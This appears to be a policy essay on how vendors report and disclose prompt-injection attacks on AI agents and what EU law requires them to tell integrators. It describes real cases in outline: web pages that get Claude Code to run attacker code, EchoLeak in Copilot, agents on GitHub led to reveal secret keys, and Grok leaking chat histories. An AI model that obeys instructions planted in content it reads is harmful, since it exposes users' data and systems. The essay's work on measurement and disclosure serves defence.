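On August 26 the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). He wanted to see how the 0.00% would hold up against an attack designed for this particular target. In 60 to 80% of runs, a user's request to summarise a website ended with the attacker's code running on the user's machine. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main attack worked in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a second version worked in three of five and four of five.

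These samples are tiny, as Rehberger says. Three successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate between about 15% and 95%. But luck can't explain the gap between his result and Anthropic's. If his attack worked 0.4% of the time, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million.

The two results measure different things, so both can be right. Trajectory Labs estimated how often an attack from a varied set, written for another model, works on Opus 5. Rehberger measured how often one attack works once a skilled person has finished developing it for this target. His 60 to 80% leaves out the ideas that failed during development, just as Anthropic's 0.00% leaves out attackers who keep working until they find something. The first kind of figure matters more to the helpdesk firm if it expects mass emails from people who have never heard of it, and the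 second matters more if one successful attack would be worth weeks of somebody's effort.

It isn't settled that Rehberger's attack was a prompt injection. Willison first described it as one, but added a correction on August 30 after a reader objected that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The attack exploited the agent's working environment. Under a strict definition, it would not count towards an injection rate, and a perfect score on injection would leave the user just as exposed. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports Anthropic's position that the behaviour is working as designed. An integrator needs to know how often outside content leads to a harmful action, whether or not the attack is classed as prompt injection.

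### How much uncertainty is left?

A vendor that has measured a rate on a limited sample can also publish the margin of error. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, does this for 22 models. It gives GPT-6 Astra a rate of 7.6%, plus or minus 3.8 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 a rate of 10.0%, plus or minus 4.2 points. The ranges overlap so much that an integrator shouldn't choose between the two models on this evidence, though a purchasing manager who saw only the rates might well do so.

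PromptArmor also states that it ran each test five times and set every model to medium effort. As with Trajectory Labs' ten runs, if runs of the same test tend to agree, a margin of error that treats them as separate evidence will be too narrow. Readers can check for this if a report gives both the number of scenarios and the number of runs.

### What to publish with every rate

An integrator needs to know seven things to interpret a published rate. The table applies them to the two Auto Mode results.

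| What to state | Trajectory Labs' test | Rehberger's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model and product version | Opus 5 at high effort, in Claude Code v2.1.205 | Opus 5 in Claude Code |
| Surface | Coding agent with browser tools | Coding agent asked to summarise a website |
| Safeguards | Auto mode on; safeguards built into Anthropic's own Chrome extension not tested | Auto mode on |
| Attacker | Varied attacks optimised against Opus 4.7 | One researcher, with attacks aimed at this target |
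| Attempts | 0 of 720, from 72 scenarios run ten times each | 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 |
| Harm | Irreversible actions such as data theft, fraud or phishing | The attacker's code ran |
| Date | Versions available on July 17, 2026 | Published August 26, 2026 |

In the table, the results no longer look contradictory, and differences between the attackers account for most of the gap. Anthropic deserves credit for including everything in the middle column in its post, but the 0.00% can mislead integrators when it is quoted without those details.

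A platform vendor can cover this list in a few sentences. Instead of "3%", the helpdesk firm's vendor could write: "In October 2026 an outside tester emailed attacks to our refund agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna at medium reasoning with our filters on. The tester made 50 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and could rewrite the attack after every failure. The agent paid an unauthorised refund in 60 of the 2,000 attempts, and at least once in nine of the 40 scenarios." These figures are invented, but with real ones the firm could compare the tested setup with its own and decide where to set the refund limit.

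### Existing proposals

Existing proposals cover most of the seven items. VentureBeat wants rates for each surface and for repeated attempts. Conley and Chang want developers to publish results for single messages and conversations side by side, and to document how settings such as reasoning affect safety. They also note that current US guidance, including a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity from the standards agency NIST, calls for adversarial testing without specifying its form. A vendor can therefore follow that guidance and still publish only a percentage.

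Conley and Chang also ask for every new model to come with a separate rate for each attack strategy, such as role-play. This would help developers, who can train against the strategies that work best. It is less useful to the helpdesk firm, which can't retrain the model and doesn't know which strategy an attacker will pick. If a vendor has room for only one breakdown, integrators would gain more from rates by surface.

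The TAIRC article proposes the most detailed public report, which would also cover the scoring rules, the kinds of failure found, whether the tester checked again after a fix, and the remaining risk. The article distinguishes between a model proposing a harmful action, an application attempting it but being stopped, and an application completing it. This is more useful than a single "harm" entry whenever software outside the model can block an action. If the helpdesk agent requests a £500 refund and the £50 limit stops it, the model has failed but the shop has lost nothing. A vendor that counts only completed refunds will report a lower rate than one that counts requests, and an integrator with no limit of its own needs the higher figure.

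The article also recommends testing whether the agent can still do its job. The result should appear with any attack success rate that depends on a safeguard, because an agent that refuses every email would score 0%. With that addition, the list covers what an integrator needs for a first decision. The longer report would suit a bank or public body with staff to read it.

### Would a standard test invite cheating?

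One objection to having every vendor report the same test is that developers would train their models to pass it. This is a real risk, because a model that has learned to resist 2,000 known attacks may be no better against the next one. Arena's organisers give each developer the attacks that worked on its own models, so that it can improve those models. This makes the models safer, but it also makes the attacks less useful for testing the next release.

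The seven items avoid much of the problem because they standardise how vendors report a result and leave the choice of test open. A vendor could still pick an easy test, but integrators could see that from the entries for the attacker and the attempts. For example, "one attempt each from a public list" looks like a weaker test than "50 attempts each from an outside tester who could adapt".

Integrators who want to compare vendors will still need some common tests, and testers have ways to keep these new to vendors. Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios from Anthropic. CAISI developed its attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another. Dziemian and colleagues withhold most of their attacks from the public and plan to update their test every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. In each case, the vendor knows what kind of test to expect but hasn't seen the attacks.

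New tests make it harder to compare results over time. Readers could tell that Gray Swan's enlarged benchmark was harder than the old one only because Anthropic published results for Opus 5 on both versions. Testers could run at least one old model through every new test to show how much of a change in scores comes from the test.

A vendor can state all seven items without publishing anything an attacker could reuse, so the need to keep attacks secret doesn't justify omitting any of them. The TAIRC article proposes a public report and a separate restricted record, which would hold the exact attacks and go only to the people who need to reproduce or fix the failure.

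## When a working attack is found, who is told?

A researcher who finds a working prompt injection attack usually tells the vendor of the affected product. Whether customers hear about it then depends on the vendor and the researcher. Software makers have long had a routine for disclosing vulnerabilities, but AI vendors follow it inconsistently.

### Disclosure in ordinary software

The security industry's usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, and the public hears about it only after the maker has had enough time to deal with it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) traces this practice back about 30 years.

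Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious file can take over the program that the helpdesk firm uses to open email attachments. The researcher tells the program's maker, and they agree on a date for going public. The firm doesn't hear about the flaw yet, but it gains some time because most attackers don't know about it either. The flaw then gets a shared identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, so the firm can tell when a news story, an alert from its security scanner and a notice from the maker all concern the same flaw. When the maker releases a fixed version, the firm can install it. A public advisory then lists the affected versions, a severity rating and often a workaround, so the firm can check whether it is still affected.

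The CVE Program authorises organisations, including many software makers, to assign identifiers to flaws, but it doesn't impose a timetable. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), these organisations should publicise a flaw and give it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the maker needs to act or assess the risk. An integrator is assessing such a risk when it decides how large a refund its agent may pay.

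### Where prompt injection doesn't fit

The helpdesk firm's agent builder runs on the vendor's servers, so the firm has no version number to compare and no update to install. The vendor can add a filter overnight and tell nobody. The firm then gets the protection without doing anything, but it has no reason to check whether someone used the attack on its agent the week before. The CVE rules allow for hosted products and have a tag for flaws that affect only those products.

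Fixes for prompt injection are also rarely complete, but under the rules a flaw should get an identifier whether or not a fix exists. However, a rule that the program clarified in August 2026 excludes most ways of getting around a defence that is imperfect by nature, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in how it was built. A reworded email that gets past an injection filter would therefore probably not qualify, but a flaw in an agent builder that let any email trigger a refund without the approval its settings required probably would.

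The same weakness can affect many products. Under the rules, these products should get separate identifiers unless they share the vulnerable code. Two helpdesk agents from different companies may follow instructions in the same malicious email without having any code in common, so somebody has to find and report the problem in each. An integrator that saw an identifier for a competitor's agent and none for its own might wrongly conclude that its own was safe.

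Machine learning has fit awkwardly into the CVE system for years. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found a vulnerability in Cylance's malware detector. CERT, a centre that coordinates disclosure, published a note about the vulnerability, but it never received a CVE identifier. The current rules forbid using the type of technology, including AI, as the only basis for deciding whether to assign one. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), a working group has drafted a playbook on when AI flaws such as prompt injection should get identifiers. The group found that most problems arise in applications built on models, not in the models themselves. That would suit an integrator that doesn't know which model it uses, because the identifier would refer to a product it does know.

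### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an email could make its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, leak a company's data without the user clicking on anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft finalised its patch in May and that Aim Labs published its findings on June 11. Windows Central (2025) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, assigned it the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft said no attacker had accessed sensitive user data.

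For about five months, companies using Copilot had a critical weakness they didn't know about. Aim Labs released the details only after Microsoft had dealt with the problem (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Publishing earlier would have let cautious customers switch Copilot off, but it would also have given attackers months to use the flaw against everyone else. If Microsoft is right that nobody exploited the flaw, keeping it secret probably protected customers.

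From June 11 a Copilot customer could learn how serious the flaw had been and that there was nothing to install. Companies using other assistants still had to find out whether theirs had a similar flaw, since Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The helpdesk firm could have asked its vendor whether the agent builder was open to anything like EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). A small customer can ask that without a security team, and a vendor can answer it without revealing how an attack works.

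### Three agents on GitHub

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs on code stored on GitHub, for example when somebody posts a comment. The researcher Aonan Guan, with help from two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, hijacked three AI agents that run on it: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. In each case, text that an outsider could post led the agent to reveal secret keys.

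The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* gives the timeline. Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. In November the company raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. It also updated the security advice in its documentation. GitHub first called his report a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid too. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reported on April 15 that none of the vendors had assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory.

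The vendors couldn't argue here that customers had no version to update, because some customers had pinned their systems to a particular release of these tools. The Next Web points out that those customers might never learn they were exposed. Scanners had no identifier to look for, and security teams had no advisory to track. This is the problem that ordinary disclosure solves best, since only customers can replace the old versions they are running.

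In an honest advisory, the vendors would have had to disclose that their fixes were partial. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google added protective instructions to its agent's system prompt, and Anthropic blocked one of the tools its agent could use. Guan thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with new wording, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass. GitHub classed its flaw as a known architectural limitation. Even without a complete fix, customers could have acted on an advisory by removing secret keys from any job in which the agent read outsiders' text.

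Customers might have noticed the new advice if they reread Anthropic's documentation. Otherwise, they had to wait until Guan went public in April, about six months after his report to Anthropic. He expected the same pattern to affect any agent that combines untrusted text with tools and secrets, including email agents and others outside GitHub.

The Next Web attributes the vendors' silence partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in agents. That makes an advisory hard to write, but it doesn't justify sending customers none. A vendor also can't block a CVE identifier on its own. Once a flaw is public, if the organisation with the first right to assign an identifier refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the CVE rules require a body above it to decide whether the flaw qualifies.

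### Grok

The security company Adversa AI, in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), describes an attack on xAI's chatbot Grok. A user who asked Grok to summarise a malicious web page could have their chat history sent to the attacker, with no warning. Adversa reported this to xAI on June 3, 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and didn't reply when Adversa wrote again on August 4 and August 10. The attack still worked on August 19. Adversa published its findings the next day but withheld the working attack text. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared.

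Grok's users therefore heard about the problem from Adversa, 11 weeks after xAI did. They could then at least stop asking Grok to read unfamiliar pages. Integrators could check their own agents for the same weakness, which Adversa attributes to the software around the model. Adversa recommends processing outside content where the agent has no tools or credentials, and requiring approval before the agent contacts a new address. Adversa sells a product that enforces such controls, but the advice is sound and doesn't depend on which model an agent uses.

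Adversa also got Google's Gemini to produce forbidden content, but didn't tell Google, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. By August the method worked much less often on Gemini. Adversa can't tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both. An integrator using Gemini wouldn't know either, and couldn't tell whether another update might bring the problem back.

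| | EchoLeak | GitHub Actions agents | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor told | January 2025 | October 2025 (Anthropic) | June 3, 2026 |
| Public told | June 11, 2025 | April 15, 2026 | August 20, 2026 |
| Fix at that point | In place on Microsoft's servers | Partial | None |
| CVE identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | None reported | None reported |
| What customers could do on hearing | Ask other vendors about similar flaws | Update, and remove secrets from the agent's reach | Keep the agent away from untrusted pages |

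These three cases became public because researchers chose to write about them. If a vendor finds an attack itself and fixes it quietly on its own servers, nobody outside can count it, so the cases can't show how often customers go uninformed.

A CVE identifier alone also gives customers less information than it used to. SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026) reports that on April 15 the US standards agency gave up its goal of fully analysing every CVE, after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now concentrates on the most dangerous flaws, so customers depend more on the vendor's advisory to learn how the others affect them.

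### Should researchers publish attacks that work?

Vendors generally ask researchers to report successful injections privately. In an April 2025 mbgsec post, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, the security researcher Michael Bargury argues that this practice misleads customers. Blocking one prompt does little, because another will turn up, often the same day. Calling the flaw "fixed" hides the lasting risk, which comes from how much the vendor allows the agent to do. He would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture and treat individual injections like malware, which defenders share publicly as soon as they can.

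Later events give his argument some support. In August 2026, more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, Ars Technica reported that other researchers had made Copilot leak a password from a user's inbox. A customer who had read in 2025 that Microsoft had solved the problem might have given Copilot too much access.

Disesdi Susanna Cox also assumes that nobody can patch prompt injection, but she reaches the opposite conclusion. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, quotes her argument that testers who publish their prompts endanger every client they have had. She argues that hardening a system against even 50,000 prompts leaves a nearly infinite number of variations, and that an attacker can adjust a published prompt until it works.

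Miessler disagrees. He argues that defenders need to know how attacks work, and that controls which stop only 50% to 90% of them are still worth having. He also thinks attackers can already build tools that generate and combine prompts, so publishing attacks teaches capable attackers little. But he and the testers he knows share techniques and categories rather than publish the exact prompts that worked against customers. He and Cox are therefore closer on whether to post a working attack on a live product than their dispute suggests.

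Bargury's comparison with malware is weakest on the same question. As he notes, defenders usually share a malware file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. It lets them recognise the file but not run it. An injection has no useful equivalent, because changing one word changes the hash and may leave the attack just as effective. To give other defenders something they could use, a researcher would have to share the attack itself or describe how it works.

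### What helps attackers more than defenders?

Much of the disagreement goes away if you distinguish four things a vendor or researcher could disclose: that a weakness exists, how often an attack succeeds, what class of attack it is, and the text of the attack.

A vendor can warn integrators that a weakness exists without saying where it is. The helpdesk firm could then require a person to approve refunds until the vendor has dealt with the problem. The warning would be of little use to an attacker, who can assume that most agents have a weakness. A message such as "We are fixing a serious injection flaw in agents that read email, so please turn on approvals" would be enough.

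Success rates also help defenders more than attackers. An attacker could use them to pick the weakest product, but can get similar information by sending a few hundred emails. The firm has fewer ways to find out, especially if a router keeps changing its model. The exception is a very high success rate on a named product that the vendor hasn't fixed, because publishing it could attract attackers. Even then, the vendor could tell its customers privately, since they most need to know.

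Whether to publish the class of attack is harder to decide. In January 2026, for example, researchers showed that calendar invitations could carry instructions to Gemini. Anyone who read that could disconnect the calendar from their agent, but a skilled attacker could also work out how to carry out the attack. Whether publishing does more good than harm depends mainly on whether customers can protect themselves. If they can, the vendor should publish the class and the workaround together once it has a fix, and a researcher can reasonably do so if the vendor stops replying, as xAI did. If only the vendor can act, publishing early mostly helps attackers.

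The text of a working attack helps attackers more than defenders. Someone with no skill can paste it into an email, and it may work on other vendors' models too, as the Arena's repeat tests showed. An integrator that blocks the text stops only that wording. Model developers can train on it and testers can use it to check whether a fix holds, but both groups are small enough to receive it privately. Miessler points out that attackers can generate their own prompts, which makes publication less harmful. But defenders can generate test prompts in the same way, so publication is also less useful to them.

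This leaves the helpdesk firm without the attack text, which it might want for testing its own agent. The vendor could instead run the attack on the firm's agent and report the result.

### How the Arena shared its attacks

The Arena's organisers had thousands of successful attacks to protect or publish. Dziemian and colleagues describe how they divided them up:

| Recipient | What it received |
|---|---|
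| Developers that took part | All attack data on their own models and on open-weight models |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Everything |
| The public | 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, and the software for running the tests |

The organisers chose the 95 attacks, about 1% of the total, from those that had not worked on any closed model. Researchers can therefore study real examples without getting a set of attacks that works on the most widely used commercial products. The scheme, which other testers could easily copy, also gives the most dangerous material to the people best able to use it for defence.

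This disclosure arrangement does have drawbacks. Companies that run Qwen bear most of the risk from the public release, and an integrator may not know that its platform runs Qwen. Developers also don't receive the attacks that beat their rivals' closed models, although some of these would probably work on the developers' own models too. The two government institutes can see which attacks work on more than one developer's models and could warn the developers affected.

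Platform vendors and integrators have no tier of their own. A platform vendor that buys in a closed model receives only what the public receives, even though it decides how emails reach the model. However, the organisers offer to run the full benchmark for others on request, so a platform vendor could learn how its system performs without receiving the attacks.

### Getting a report to everyone it affects

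Guan had to report his attack to three companies separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts, and found this to be a common problem. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53 and used incompatible categories. Researchers often didn't know which systems existed or what each one accepted, and organisations that received reports didn't pass them on by default.

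FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting system with six required fields. It produces a machine-readable report and, if the reporter agrees, sends it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google collaborated on developing it. The system would have saved Guan some work, but it wouldn't have notified the companies using the three agents, because it doesn't send reports to integrators.

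*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres that label each report and send it to whoever subscribes to that label. In its example, Meta subscribes to "Llama 3.3". This proposal could be adapted so that integrators subscribe to the name of their model, perhaps learning only that an attack exists and what class it belongs to. An integrator that doesn't know its model could subscribe to the name of its platform, but this would work only if the platform vendor added that name to reports about the models the platform uses.

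The CVE Program has run into a similar difficulty with ordinary software. At a forum it held in July (CVE Program, 2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to all the products that contain it. A company can ease that problem by publishing a list of the components in its software, but a platform vendor that keeps its model secret leaves the most important component off the list.

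The CVE Program's newest scheme for AI companies, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, would let leading AI developers assign identifiers to flaws that their models find in other companies' software. Participants must notify the affected supplier before disclosing a flaw publicly. The pilot adds no duty for these developers to tell their own customers about injection attacks on their models.

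Secrecy about the model also makes it harder for integrators to report attacks. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it (for example, through a website, an API or another company's product) to fix a flaw. If the helpdesk firm caught an email that had tricked its agent into paying a refund, it could supply the email and the time, but not the model or version. Its only practical option would be to tell the platform vendor, which could look up the model and forward the report. If the vendor just added a filter and closed the ticket, the model's developer and other companies using the same model would never hear about the attack.

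## What does the law require vendors to tell integrators?

The EU's AI Act requires model developers to inform the companies that build on their models, and there is a good argument that this should include information about prompt injection. But the helpdesk firm builds on a platform, so the developer may only have to inform the platform vendor. No other law in the EU, the US or the UK clearly requires anyone to tell the helpdesk firm about prompt injection.

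### What the AI Act asks of model developers

Under the Act, a model that can perform many different tasks, such as GPT-6 Astra, is a general-purpose AI model. The company that develops one and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's "provider", even if the company is based outside the EU. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to prepare documentation for companies that intend to integrate the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must also include at least the items in Annex XII. An FAQ from the European Commission adds that providers must supply the documentation without being asked.

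The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires a general description of the model, covering:

- its intended tasks and the kinds of system it can go into
- its acceptable use policy and licence
- its release date and methods of distribution
- how it interacts with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the type and format of its inputs and outputs.

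The developer must also describe the technical means for integrating the model, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the data it used for training, testing and validation.

Nothing on the list covers resistance to attack. The closest item is the one on data, which might require a developer to disclose that it tested the model on emails with hidden instructions, but not how often the model followed them.

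### Do "limitations" include attack success rates?

Article 53 joins its two requirements with "and", so a developer has to both give integrators a good understanding of the model and complete Annex XII. The first requirement would be redundant if completing Annex XII always gave integrators that understanding. A model's tendency to follow instructions in emails is plainly a limitation for a company building an email agent.

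The strongest counterargument comes from the same article, which requires developers to document "the results of its evaluation" for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The paragraph about integrators doesn't include that phrase, which suggests that the legislators deliberately limited the requirement to regulators. The Commission's FAQ also describes the integrators' documentation as little more than the Annex XII items. That FAQ isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

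I think the Act requires a warning about prompt injection but probably not an attack success rate. A developer that knows its model sometimes follows instructions planted in text, and doesn't mention it, hasn't given integrators a good understanding of the model. The developer could argue that one sentence, such as "The model may follow instructions in untrusted content," is enough. A court might demand more, because that sentence is true of every model and wouldn't help an integrator distinguish a model with an attack success rate of 0.5% from one with a rate of 8.5%.

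The duty also doesn't cover every model yet. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to document models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. A platform that runs an old model to save money may therefore be using one without this documentation.

### Asking for more under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, lets integrators request information that Annex XII leaves out. Under Measure 1.2, signatories must publish contact details for such requests. If a downstream provider needs additional information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own product and to comply with the Act, signatories must supply it within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances.

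A reluctant developer could give three replies. It could read the measure as requiring both purposes, and refuse a company like the helpdesk firm, whose product has few obligations under the Act. It could claim a trade secret, which the measure protects. That would be reasonable for the text of working attacks or the design of a classifier, but a weak excuse for withholding an attack success rate when Anthropic and OpenAI already publish similar figures. Or it could say that it never measured the rate. The measure obliges signatories to share information, but I don't read it as obliging them to run new tests.

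A specific request is harder to avoid answering. For example, an integrator could ask for the attack success rate of GPT-5.6 Luna against instructions planted in tool output, at medium reasoning, with only the safeguards that API customers get. The developer couldn't answer that with a link to a summary.

Signatories also commit to updating their documentation when they release a new version of a model and to keeping the old documentation for 10 years. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) states that following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act, so an integrator can still argue that Article 53 entitles it to more.

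### What the standard form leaves out

The Code comes with a *Model Documentation Form* that marks who should receive each item. Regulators get their items on request, and downstream providers should get theirs without having to ask.

| Item | Regulators | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model name and public versions | Yes | Yes |
| Base model, if the developer modified an existing one | Yes | Yes |
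| Evidence of authenticity, such as a file hash or service address | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Yes | A range |
| How the developer trained the model, and why it made its main design choices | Yes | No |
| Attack success rates | No field | No field |

An integrator that relies on the form will learn whether its model has more than a trillion parameters, but not how often the model follows instructions in a malicious email. The integrator also won't get the evidence of authenticity, although it has the most use for a way to check that it is getting the model it pays for.

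The line for the base model would have helped Cursor's customers, who learned from outsiders that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. By Cursor's figures, its training used about three times as much compute as the Kimi base, or about nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model on the EU market, Cursor must provide documentation for it.

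Even so, the law might not have required Cursor to name Kimi. A company that modifies a model has duties only for the modification and the new training data. Documenting changes to a model without naming it is hard, but Annex XII doesn't list the base model as a required item. The form does have a line for it, but Cursor hasn't committed to using the form because it hasn't signed the Code.

### Who has signed, and what has the AI Office done?

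*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it hasn't promised to answer integrators within 14 days. Meta, Alibaba, Nvidia and Moonshot aren't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 53 and show the AI Office another adequate way of doing so.

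The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. The other, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, also covered copyright.

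In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It wanted to know how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

None of these reported requests concerned what developers tell integrators. An integrator can raise the subject through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The complaint can't be anonymous, and it must give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The integrator must also explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, which the helpdesk firm would have trouble doing.

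### Is the helpdesk firm a downstream provider?

The Act defines a downstream provider as the provider of an AI system "which integrates an AI model". According to SpringLex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, the model can be the provider's own or supplied by another company under a contract. The helpdesk firm sells its agent under its own name, so it is probably the provider of an AI system. But it only wrote instructions and connected tools in an agent builder. The platform vendor integrated the model, and the firm's only contract is with that vendor. Article 53 also refers to companies that "intend to integrate" a model, and the firm can hardly intend to integrate a model whose name it doesn't know. On this reading, the firm is not a downstream provider, and the Act doesn't require the model's developer to tell it anything.

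A broader reading is possible. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes the downstream channel as open to providers of a system "containing an integrated GPAI model from another provider", where GPAI means general-purpose AI. The helpdesk agent contains such a model, whoever put it there. I think the narrow reading fits the definition better, but the Commission's description gives the firm a reasonable argument for the broader one.

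Winning that argument wouldn't help much while the model's name is secret, because the firm wouldn't know which developer to ask. Article 53 doesn't require the platform vendor to name the model unless the vendor is also the model's provider. The firm would be in a much stronger position if it used an agent builder that OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own models, because it would have a contract with the developer.

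A platform vendor that buys its model from another company is clearly a downstream provider and can use Measure 1.2 to request information about the model. Article 53 does not require it to share the answer with its customers. The Code also requires anyone who receives information from the form to respect its confidentiality, which gives the vendor a reason to refuse.

An integrator can request information from a model's developer even if someone else chose the model. If a firm works under a contract that names a single approved model, and the firm calls that model's API directly, it still integrates the model in the ordinary sense of the word.

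### Stronger duties for high-risk systems

The Act has much stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used in employment, education and law enforcement. Suppose the helpdesk firm adapts its agent to read job applications and rank the candidates. Article 15 would then require the agent to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities, including attempts by applicants who hide instructions in their CVs.

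*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that these requirements apply to the whole system, while robustness research mostly examines models. The firm would therefore be responsible for how its agent performs with a model it can't examine.

Article 25 gives the firm two ways to get help from its suppliers. One is paragraph 4, which requires the firm to have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool or service for its high-risk product. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the firm needs to comply with the Act. This requirement covers the platform vendor even if the vendor didn't make the model.

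Under paragraph 2, when a company gives an ordinary AI system a new, high-risk purpose, the original provider must cooperate with that company. Amendments made in 2026, shown in the European Commission's *Article 25*, require the provider to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" where relevant and to give targeted access for testing. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a platform vendor to share its prompt injection results. But the duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, which it can do with a sentence in its terms.

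Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, analyses a case much like this one, in which a company builds a high-risk system on a platform that uses another developer's model. Read literally, paragraph 4 requires a separate agreement with every supplier, including some the company may be unable to identify. Schnurr instead recommends passing information down the chain, from the developer to the platform vendor and then to the company that the vendor has a contract with. For Article 15, he suggests that suppliers share possible vulnerabilities, the safeguards they have added, how they tested performance, and updates as they become available. Suppliers should send some of this without being asked, because the customer may not know that anything has changed.

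That arrangement would suit the helpdesk firm, which would have only one company to ask. Schnurr's other recommendations are less helpful to integrators. He would apply the duty only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and would generally let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. These limits would suit large suppliers. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although the views are Schnurr's own.

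None of these duties will help integrators soon. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. An agent that only answers shoppers and pays refunds would probably never count as high-risk.

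### The exemption for open models

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, don't have to prepare documentation for integrators. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Many useful models fall below that threshold. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token of training data. For a model with 27 billion parameters and an assumed 40 trillion tokens, that gives

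6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴

This is about two-thirds of the threshold, so the developer could be exempt. A platform vendor that hosts the model and changes it only slightly doesn't become its provider, so if the developer is exempt, no company has to prepare documentation for integrators.

The reasoning behind the exemption is that anyone can examine an open model. But an integrator can't do that if the platform keeps the model's name secret or if it can't afford the testing. The worst performers on prompt injection in Gray Swan's tracker are also open-weight models, so the exemption may remove documentation where integrators need it most.

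Paragraph 4 of Article 25 is stricter. It exempts open-source tools and components from the written agreement, but not general-purpose models.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

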